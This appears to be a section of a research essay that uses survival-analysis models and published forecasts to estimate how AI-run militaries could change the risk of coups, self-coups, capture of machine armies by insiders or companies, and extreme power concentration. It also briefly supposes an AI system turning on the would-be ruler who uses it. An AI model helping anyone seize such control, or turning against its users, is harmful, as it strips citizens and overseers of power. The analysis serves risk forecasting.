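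Published multipliers are also for a different kind of event, officers' coups in poor countries. In the United States, machine soldiers would mainly affect the risk of a self-coup, which the standard coup data exclude, and a domestic AI company could try to seize control of those soldiers. The published multipliers are little help in estimating either risk.

China resembles more of the cases in the data because it is an autocracy with a ruling party. But that resemblance may also make the published figures too strong for China. Its army has had party commissars, like those in Soviet client states, since before the People's Republic existed. If the commissars already prevent most plots, software that watches the same officers has fewer left to prevent.

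Differences among autocracies are also evidence against a single multiplier. For example, highly personalist rulers mostly stay in power after military defeat, and only some states rent AI that a foreign government could switch off.

### Combining AI with other risks

If AI multiplies the coup hazard by 5 and defeat in war multiplies it by 8, a Cox model without interactions puts a state with both at 40 times its baseline. With a baseline hazard of 4% a year, the combined hazard is 160% a year, which implies an 80% chance of at least one coup attempt within a year.

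The two factors could instead add to the risk separately. AI alone would add 16 percentage points to the 4% baseline and defeat would add 28, for a total hazard rate of 48% a year, which means a 38% chance within twelve months. This would make sense if AI helped one set of plotters, such as the staff who hold the credentials, while defeat angered another, such as the generals.

AI might even cancel the effect of defeat, since a machine army doesn't turn against a leader who loses a war. The combined hazard would then be only 20% a year. The same two multipliers therefore give a hazard of 20%, 48% or 160% a year, depending on how the factors combine.

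Researchers can let the data decide by adding an interaction term:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(b1x1 + b2x2 + b3x1x2)

Here x1 is 1 for a state with a machine army, x2 is 1 for a state that has just lost a war, and exp(b3) is the extra multiplier when both are true. This multiplier equals 1 if the factors multiply and 1/8 if defeat stops mattering. To estimate it, a researcher would need data on states with machine armies that had lost wars.

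Protective factors raise the same difficulty. If splitting up the army halves successful coups and AI monitoring prevents 80% of them, multiplication gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. That assumes the two measures work independently. If monitoring would have caught every plot that the divided army stops, the combined multiplier is 0.2, and splitting up the army adds nothing. The IMF found that low growth, inflation and conflict amplify one another, so some combinations of risk factors may raise the hazard by more than the product of their multipliers.

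### Near-zero baselines and new routes to power

In a state that has never had a coup, the multiplier may matter less than the baseline. Take a multiplier of 20 and three possible baselines for a long-established democracy:

| Baseline hazard | Ten-year chance with a multiplier of 20 | Chance that 2,250 country-years contain no attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 18% | 11% |
| 0.01% a year | 2% | 80% |
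| 0.001% a year | 0.2% | 98% |

The last column describes thirty democracies that each went 75 years without an attempt. Their record is consistent with all three baselines, and even a record several times as long would not be enough to distinguish the second from the third. Yet the resulting forecasts differ by a factor of about 90. The baseline is uncertain by a factor of 100, far more than the factor of 4 between a multiplier of 5 and one of 20.

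Multiplication also fails when AI creates a new way to take power. For example, no hacker or company executive has ever captured an army of machines, because no such army has existed. The historical hazard is therefore zero, and multiplying it by any constant still gives zero.

Suppose that automating a state's forces creates a 0.2% annual risk that someone captures them, whatever the state's previous risk of a coup. In a state with a baseline of 0.1%, the total hazard rises to 0.3%, a multiplier of 3. In a state with a baseline of 4%, it rises to 4.2%, a multiplier of 1.05, and in one with a baseline of 0.001%, the multiplier is 201. The multipliers differ only because the baselines differ, since AI adds the same risk in all three states.

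A very large multiplier for a stable democracy isn't necessarily absurd, since it may just be an awkward way of expressing a small new risk. But the forecaster should be able to name the new route to a coup or breakdown and defend its rate directly, because readers can't check that rate from the multiplier.

### Other models and the data they need

**An added hazard.** The simplest way to represent a new route is to add its rate to the old one:

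h(t) = h0(t) + a × x

Here x is 1 after automation and a is the yearly rate of the new event. Gassebner and colleagues already model causes of coups in roughly this way, using linear models. Nobody can yet estimate a from data on coups, but a forecaster can calculate it from its components. If 20 people hold credentials that could redirect the machines, each has a 0.1% chance a year of trying, and one attempt in ten succeeds, then a is 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.2% a year. Security exercises and records of insider attacks could help estimate each of these figures.

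**A multiplier that changes over time.** Crossing hazards call for a coefficient that depends on the time since automation began:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(b(t) × x)

The researcher might estimate one value of b for the first two years and another for later years, or let b change smoothly over time. Either approach requires the date on which each state began to automate and enough events in each period. With a baseline of 4% a year, she would need about 54 automating states and 54 similar states that were not automating to show that a multiplier of 3 in the first two years was not due to chance. The expected number of attempts would be about 13 in the first group and 4 in the second, which is just enough for the multiplier's 95% interval to exclude 1.

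**Separate hazards for competing risks.** When AI makes some ways of losing power more likely and others less likely, each route can have its own baseline and coefficient:

h(t) = h1(t) × exp(b1x) + h2(t) × exp(b2x) + ...

If the hazards are constant, the probability that a regime falls by route k within T years is

Pk = (hk / h) × (1 − exp(−hT))

where hk is the hazard of that route and h is the total. The table applies this to the earlier invented autocracy, where automation cuts the hazards of coups and uprisings by 80% but adds a 1% annual risk of capture:

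| Way the regime falls within ten years | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' coup | 16% | 3% |
| Uprising | 12% | 3% |
| Capture of the machines | 0% | 9% |
| Other causes | 12% | 13% |
| Any | 39% | 27% |

Other causes end slightly more regimes after automation, even though their hazard is unchanged, because more regimes survive long enough to be exposed to them. A single multiplier of 0.64 for the total would hide both this increase and the shift from coups to capture.

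The data must record how each ruler fell and include enough cases of each type of removal. The method also normally assumes that the types are independent, but mass protests may well prompt officers to launch a coup. Chiozza and Goemans tested this assumption for regular and forcible removal. Most of their results supported it, but one of their two tests splits the data at random and can produce a different result each time.

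Some states may have practically no risk of a coup. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) therefore used a split-population model, which estimates both whether a country is at risk and, if it is, when an irregular change of leader will occur. The data contained 45 such changes in about 26,000 country-months between 2001 and 2014, a rate of roughly 2% per country per year. The paper treated countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Sweden as practically immune.

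Let π be the probability that a country is immune, f(t) the probability density of an event at time t for a country at risk, and S(t) the probability that such a country lasts until t without one. A country that has an event contributes (1 − π) × f(t) to the likelihood, since it cannot have been immune. One that has had no event contributes π + (1 − π) × S(t), because it was either immune or at risk and lucky. The forecast is then

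hazard = (probability of being at risk) × (hazard if at risk)

AI could change either the chance that a state is at risk or the hazard it faces if it is. Suppose a democracy has a 2% chance of being at risk and a hazard of 5% a year if it is, so its overall hazard is 0.1% a year. If AI raises both figures to 10%, the overall hazard becomes 1% a year. The multiplier is 10, of which a factor of 2 comes from greater danger in states already at risk. The other factor of 5 comes from states that lose their immunity, for instance because their soldiers' loyalty to the constitution no longer protects them.

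Beger and colleagues delivered their forecast on 8 May 2014 and placed Thailand among the five countries at highest risk. Thailand's army seized power two weeks later. That success does not test the claim that Sweden is immune, since Sweden's record would look the same if its risk were merely very low. The model's training data also codes periods that end in an event as at risk and periods still running as not at risk, although some countries in the second group may just not have had their event yet.

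Their outcome also combines several routes to power. Classic military coups made up 35% of the irregular changes and mass protests 38%. A ruler with loyal machines might be safer from both, but a takeover by a plotter who captured the machines would fit neither category. A split-population model for AI would need to treat these routes separately and, above all, would need examples of states that lost their immunity when they automated.

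Forecasters who expect a sharper break could let the hazard jump between political eras, or replace the yearly rate with one probability for a single decisive opportunity.

### When one number is good enough

A constant multiplier can still be defended as an average. If the baseline is constant, the chance of an event over a given period depends only on the average multiplier during that period. A multiplier that falls from 3 to 0.2 gives the same chance as a steady one with the same average. A forecast for one event in one country over one period therefore needs only a single multiplier.

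Researchers also disagree about how serious the statistical objections are. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, list three: fragile cases drop out at different rates, the ratio for a whole population can differ from the ratio within every group, and proportionality often fails. Bartlett and colleagues accept these points but think a hazard ratio can still describe a causal effect on a population. On their reading, a ratio of 2.3 in year five means that the hazard among surviving regimes would be 2.3 times as high if all regimes had adopted AI as if none had, but not that AI multiplies any particular regime's hazard by 2.3.

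The more elaborate models require more guesses, because there are no automated states to learn from. A forecaster who replaces one multiplier with an early multiplier, a late multiplier, a capture rate and a probability of immunity has to guess four numbers instead of one. The extra guesses are worthwhile only if someone can check them separately. An engineer may know something useful about how easily credentials could be stolen, but nobody is an expert on a single multiplier that combines credential theft with discontent among officers.

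A single multiplier is a reasonable approximation for officers' coups in a fragile state over a few years. Separate hazards are better for the breakdown of an autocracy, since some effects raise the risk and others lower it. An added hazard is the safest choice for a stable democracy, because it does not depend on a baseline that nobody can measure.

Bartlett and colleagues recommend reporting the probability of the event by chosen dates, with and without the factor. In the crossing-hazards example, the probabilities at two and ten years show the early danger and the later protection, which the average of 0.76 hides.

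## How large a multiplier the evidence supports

No state has replaced its soldiers and officials with machines, so any multiplier for AI rests on judgment. The measured effects of lost wars, foreign patrons and divided armies can still limit that judgment. A forecaster first has to make these estimates comparable and correct them for exaggeration, then decide how closely each case resembles replacing people with machines.

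### The benchmarks on a common scale

Multipliers are awkward to compare directly because protective ones lie between 0 and 1, while harmful ones have no upper limit. Taking natural logarithms puts them on a symmetric scale, where a multiplier of 5 becomes 1.6, 0.2 becomes −1.6, and 1 becomes 0. The coefficient b in a Cox model is already the natural logarithm of a multiplier.

The forecaster should also average each effect over the same ten-year period, because most of the danger from a lost war passes within two years, whereas a patron can protect a ruler for decades.

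Selective publication pushes published estimates too far from 1. A common way to shrink them is

adjusted b = b × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error and τ is the typical size of true effects. Setting τ at 0.7 amounts to assuming that about two-thirds of the factors researchers study have true multipliers between 0.5 and 2. That is a guess, but a modest value fits the finding by Gassebner and colleagues that most of the 66 proposed causes of coups they tested were not robust. For defeat in war, b is 2.096 and SE is 0.340, so the formula keeps 81% of b and the first-year multiplier falls from 8.1 to 5.5. With τ at 1 it would fall only to 6.5.

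The formula corrects for noise, which is only part of the problem. In the earlier example of selective publication, published estimates averaged 3.5 when the true multiplier was 1.65. Shrinking lowers the 3.5 to 2.3, which removes a little more than half of the exaggeration on the logarithmic scale.

| Benchmark | Event | Published peak | Ten-year average | After shrinking | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
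| Soviet sponsorship | Breakdown of an autocracy | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Parallel armed forces | Successful coup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| One point on Jin's coup-proofing index | Successful coup | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Growth ten points lower for a year | Irregular removal | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Western sanctions | Coup | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Defeat in war | Irregular removal | 8.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

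Two of the adjustments depend on further guesses. Studies of parallel forces disagree and have no common standard error, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.5. It also halves the logarithm for sanctions because Licht's estimate is much smaller.

Averaged over a decade, none of these factors even doubles the hazard after shrinking. The largest effect in the table is protective.

### From the benchmarks to AI

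The following estimates assume that a ruler has replaced most soldiers and officials with machines and controls those machines. No government is close to that point in late 2026.

**Coups against the incumbent.** Soviet commissars and parallel forces each get a weight of 3 because they are the closest comparisons: both made it harder for officers to act together against a ruler. Jin's index gets a weight of 1 because it partly measures the same parallel forces. Defeat also gets 1 because officers who will soon be replaced by machines have a motive like that of officers who have just lost a war. The weighted average of the four logarithms is −0.6, which gives a multiplier of about 0.55 for successful coups. Equal weights would give 0.7, and leaving out the Soviet clients would give 0.8.

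Someone could still capture the machines. If that possibility adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk, as in the earlier calculation with 20 credential holders, the multiplier rises to 0.65 in an average state, where a coup succeeds in about 2% of years. In a stable democracy, where the rate is 0.05%, the same addition would raise the multiplier to about 4.6. Nearly all of the 4.6 comes from the guess about capture, so the forecaster should report the added 0.2 percentage points instead of the multiplier.

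**Breakdown of an autocracy.** This multiplier is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on Soviet sponsorship and one-third on parallel forces. Parallel forces have a multiplier of 1 because they prevent coups but can lead to civil wars. The average is 0.44, which would cut the normal breakdown rate from 5.3% a year to about 2.3%. Adding 1% a year for the risk that the machines are captured or a supplier withdraws raises the multiplier to about 0.6.

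None of the benchmarks measures self-coups, so the forecaster has to use the blocked share, the fraction of otherwise feasible seizures that human refusal now prevents. If refusal blocks 80% of self-coups and machines unblock half of the blocked ones, the multiplier is 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 3. If machines unblock only 5% of them, which may be closer to the situation today, the multiplier is 1.2.

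These central figures need wide ranges because AI lies outside the sample. The logarithms of the six benchmarks have a standard deviation of about 0.63, so a forecaster predicting one of them from the other five would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2. The error for AI should be larger, because AI differs from all six more than they differ from one another. A standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale allows a typical error of a factor of 2.7 and gives an 80% range from the central figure divided by 3.6 to the central figure multiplied by 3.6. For self-coups, a standard deviation of 1.3 is more reasonable, because nobody has measured the blocked share either.

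| Event, if the ruler controls the machines | Central multiplier | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coup against the incumbent, average state | 0.65 | 0.2 to 2.3 |
| Breakdown of an autocracy | 0.6 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Self-coup | 3 | 0.6 to 16 |

The self-coup range extends below 1 because a government might buy machines that refuse illegal orders from everyone, including the president. The other two ranges extend above 1 because machines may be easier to capture than an army of people, and officers may attempt a coup before the machines arrive.

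Other weights could give a central figure for coups of 0.4 or 1. Justifying a multiplier of 10 would take much stronger evidence, because three of the four relevant benchmarks are below 1 and the fourth averages only 1.9.

### Testing five candidates

Forecasters often start from a round number instead. For five such multipliers, the next table gives the blocked share each one requires, first if AI ends all refusal and then if it unblocks only half of the blocked seizures.

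| Multiplier | Blocked share, all refusal ends | Blocked share, half unblocked | Historical comparison | Ten-year chance, 0.1% baseline | Ten-year chance, 4% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | Close to sanctions in their first year (2.2) | 2% | 55% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% | Loss of Soviet backing (4 to 6) | 5% | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | Above the first year after a lost war in Goemans's paper (8.1) | 10% | 98% |
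| 30 | 97% | 98% | Above forcible removal after defeat for leaders in general (18) | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% | Above every estimate, including the very imprecise 43 for parliamentary democracies | 63% | Nearly 100% |

The historical comparisons are with peaks in the hazard, or with an event that not every regime experiences. A forecaster who applies a multiplier of 10 to a whole decade is claiming that AI raises the hazard more in every year than a lost war does in its worst year.

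The two largest candidate multipliers, 20 and 30, are not credible for the average state. A multiplier of 20 would make it more coup-prone than Bolivia was in its worst decades, and a multiplier of 30 would give it 1.2 coup attempts a year.

In a stable democracy, a multiplier of 30 would produce a hazard of 3% a year, which is lower than the world average since 1950. The multiplier is hard to accept because it implies a blocked share of 97%, meaning that human refusal now prevents 29 self-coups for every one that takes place. The 3% rate is not absurd in itself. If the self-coup estimate follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a center of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.3, the chance that the true multiplier is above 10 is about 18%. The chance that it is above 30 is about 4%, above 100 under 1%, and below 1 about 20%.

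The choice of baseline can itself multiply the estimate. The data behind *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* cover 10,764 country-years, of which 7.8% contain a coup event, nearly twice the 4% from Powell and Thyne's list. Removing events classed as conspiracies lowers the 7.8% to 6%. Since 2010, the rate in Powell and Thyne's data has been about 1.3%. Applying a multiplier of 2 to their long-run average of 4% therefore predicts about six times as many attempts as states have had recently.

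### The argument for going beyond every benchmark

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI would remove a ruler's need for other people, which no earlier shock has done. A lost war makes soldiers less willing to defend a ruler, but whoever replaces him still needs soldiers. On this view, the historical record can't set an upper limit on the multiplier, because the benchmarks measure changes in how people use their power to refuse and AI would take away the power itself.

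Suppose that defeat multiplies irregular removals by 8.1 entirely because people stop refusing to help plotters or stand aside for them. Refusal must then have been blocking at least 88% of feasible removals before the defeat, because otherwise even ending it completely could not have raised the rate that much. If refusal had been blocking 99%, the defeat lowered this to about 92%, and ending refusal completely would have raised removals to 100 times their rate before the defeat. So the measured effect of defeat would be a minimum for the effect of ending refusal completely.

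This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because defeat also gives more people a reason to remove the ruler, and foreign armies carry out some of the removals. If defeat also doubles the number of serious plots, dividing the shrunken figure of 5.5 by two leaves a factor of only about 2.8 for refusal. The minimum share of removals that refusal must have blocked is then 64%. That minimum applies to plotters who face a ruler defended by people. It provides little evidence about a ruler defended by machines, or about a president who wants to stay in office illegally.

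Critics can also reply that other barriers remain, such as the military equipment that, as Steckler points out, people still operate by hand. These barriers lower the multiplier. If refusal now stops nine seizures for every one that succeeds, and nothing else stood in their way, ending refusal would give a multiplier of 10. But if six of the nine would have failed anyway, for lack of money or because other institutions held firm, only three more would succeed and the multiplier would be 4. A forecaster who credits refusal with preventing every seizure that never happened will therefore set the multiplier too high.

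Rivals will have AI as well. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another, and that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. If defenders' AI systems stop half of the seizures of power that would otherwise succeed, a multiplier of 10 becomes 5. But the leading companies may not stay this close. If AI sped up AI research tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations disagreed widely about how advanced AI capabilities will be distributed by 2035 (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, July 2026).

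If several companies have equally capable AI, this also protects a country less against a self-coup by its president than against a takeover by one of the companies. The president may command the army's machines while opponents in the legislature have only commercial software. Rivals' access to AI is therefore a reason to lower the multiplier for company takeovers more than the one for self-coups.

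The hardest of these disputes to settle is how much partial replacement matters. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson describes a "phase shift" at the point where machines can fully replace people. Until then, a leader must still rely on the people who work with the machines. He has also argued that loyal systems making up a tenth of the military could be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing. The two statements are compatible, but they imply very different multipliers for a half-automated army. If refusal blocks 90% of seizures, the multiplier is close to 1 when the remaining staff can still block them, 5.5 when half of the blocked seizures go through, and 10 when the automated half can act alone.

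*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, adds that would-be rulers may not want to rely on an AI system for a coup if they suspect it doesn't reliably pursue its user's goals, since it could turn on them. This would reduce the number of attempts even if human refusal were no longer an obstacle.

Despite these replies, the multiplier for self-coups in a stable democracy could exceed every benchmark, but only if refusal now blocks nearly all feasible self-coups, almost nothing else would block them, and the machines would obey the president even when an order is illegal. The self-coup range is so wide because all three conditions might hold together, but they are a poor basis for the central estimate.

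### What expert forecasts imply

Forecasters usually publish a probability rather than a multiplier. The earlier formula, M = −ln(1 − P) / (h × T), converts the probability P into a multiplier, given the baseline hazard h and the number of years T. A 20% chance over ten years, against a baseline of 0.1% a year, gives 0.223 / 0.01, or about 22. The same forecast gives a multiplier of about 223 if the baseline is 0.01% a year, and about 7 if it is 0.3%.

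The choice of dataset can determine whether the multiplier is above or below 1. A 50% chance of a coup in the average state within ten years implies a multiplier of 1.7 against the 4% baseline, but 0.9 against the 7.8% rate in the Cline Center's data.

When a forecaster gives a probability both with and without AI, no historical baseline is necessary. Davidson did so for the United States in the Future of Life Institute interview. He guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years was about 10%, and that existing political trends alone would make it perhaps 2%. The implied multiplier is

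ln(0.90) / ln(0.98) = 5.2

This is the clearest published estimate of the multiplier, and it falls well inside the range for self-coups. However, it is sensitive to its two inputs. Davidson offered both tentatively and described the second as a few percentage points. If the second were 1%, the multiplier would be 10.5, and if it were 3%, the multiplier would be 3.5. If the 10% covers only coups that use AI and the 2% is additional, the multiplier rises to 6.2.

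The average also doesn't show when the risk would rise, and Davidson ties most of the danger to AI that has automated AI research. If AI added no risk for the first ten years, the multiplier over the remaining twenty would have to be about 7.3. Davidson also considered several routes to power, including gradual backsliding and takeovers by company heads, so 5.2 is not a multiplier for coups as Powell and Thyne define them.

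*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) gives a much larger number, a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Torges gives each route to that outcome a range, using gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and then adds the midpoints. Adding them is reasonable because only one group can end up in control. Including less likely routes might bring the total to 25%.

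The 23% is the chance that people whom nobody can remove gain control of humanity's future, assuming that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If those two conditions together had a 50% chance of holding, this scenario would add only about 12 percentage points to the overall risk. The 23% is not a coup rate, because most coups do not lead to such control. One of Torges's two largest routes to it, at 2% to 10%, also needs no coup, because an autocrat who already rules a country overtakes the democracies in AI. The other is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, which could involve a self-coup.

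Control of one country does not guarantee control of the world. Torges assumes about a 70% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage over all the others. The estimate for almost every route depends on that assumption, so lowering it to 35% would cut the total to about 12%.

The formula produces no meaningful multiplier from the 23% figure, because that figure and the baselines describe different events. Over the 74 years to 2100, the formula gives 3.5 with a baseline of 0.1% a year for one stable democracy, and about 0.0005 with a baseline of 4% a year for each of 195 states.

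Torges also leaves out cases in which power concentrates without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could happen if companies that profit from replacing workers use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion in ways that speed up the replacement. Citizens could lose most of their influence this way while the coup hazard stayed at its baseline, so a multiplier on the coup rate would not measure the loss.

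Other published forecasts are less useful for estimating a multiplier. 80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration likely enough to be very concerning but gives no overall probability. It cites Metaculus forecasters, who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. That bears on how soon machines can replace soldiers, but one weapon system is far from an army, and the forecast does not cover whom the system would obey. A LessWrong post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, assigns more than 50% to stable autocracy as the default result of current trends. That figure cannot be converted into a multiplier because it has no baseline or fixed period, and the post's author expects parts of the argument to be wrong.

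### Reporting a range

A useful forecast specifies the event, the baseline and its source, the period, who controls the machines, and the probability with and without AI. For example, "If a stable democracy puts most of its forces under machines that obey the president, the chance of a self-coup within ten years rises from 1% to about 6%. The multiplier is probably between 0.6 and 16."

The figure of about 6% in that example is the ten-year probability averaged over the whole range of multipliers. It is higher than the 3% given by the middle multiplier, 3, because the high multipliers add more to the risk than the low ones take away. Forecasters who calculate the risk from the midpoint of their range will therefore underestimate it. They should also state how much probability they put on a multiplier below 1, since a range such as "up to 16" suggests that AI can only raise the risk.

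Asking more experts may not narrow the range. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that formal methods for collecting expert judgments are slow and expensive, and that few experts understand both AI development and the area at risk. Participants wanted to test whether language models could stand in for experts, but some worried that nobody has shown this works.

Experts' answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring and the selection of respondents among the weaknesses of expert surveys. In one survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours describes, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating all occupations, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.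 Someone collecting multipliers could have half of the experts estimate the risk with AI before the baseline risk, and the other half do the reverse, to see whether the order changes the ratio.

Agreement between experts can also be misleading. Torges draws many of the mechanisms from the report by Davidson and colleagues and from the 80,000 Hours profile by Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote that report. Treating these three sources as separate confirmation would count one line of argument three times. Averaging two estimates of equal quality reduces the standard error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

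Forecasters can count the same mechanism twice in other ways. A forecaster who has already raised the baseline because of AI should not also apply an AI multiplier. If the AI multiplier already includes a higher risk of losing a war, multiplying by the effect of defeat counts that risk again. Capture of the machines is part of both coup risk and the risk that an autocracy breaks down, so adding the two risks would count it twice.

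Estimating AI's effect separately for each occupation creates a similar problem. Suppose refusal by soldiers blocks 90% of seizures, so replacing them gives a multiplier of 10, and refusal by officials blocks 80%, which gives 5. Multiplying these gives 50, which is correct only if the two groups together block 98%. If officials stop only seizures that soldiers would also have stopped, the groups together block 90%, and replacing both gives 10. Before multiplying, the forecaster should ask which seizures each group stops that the other would not.
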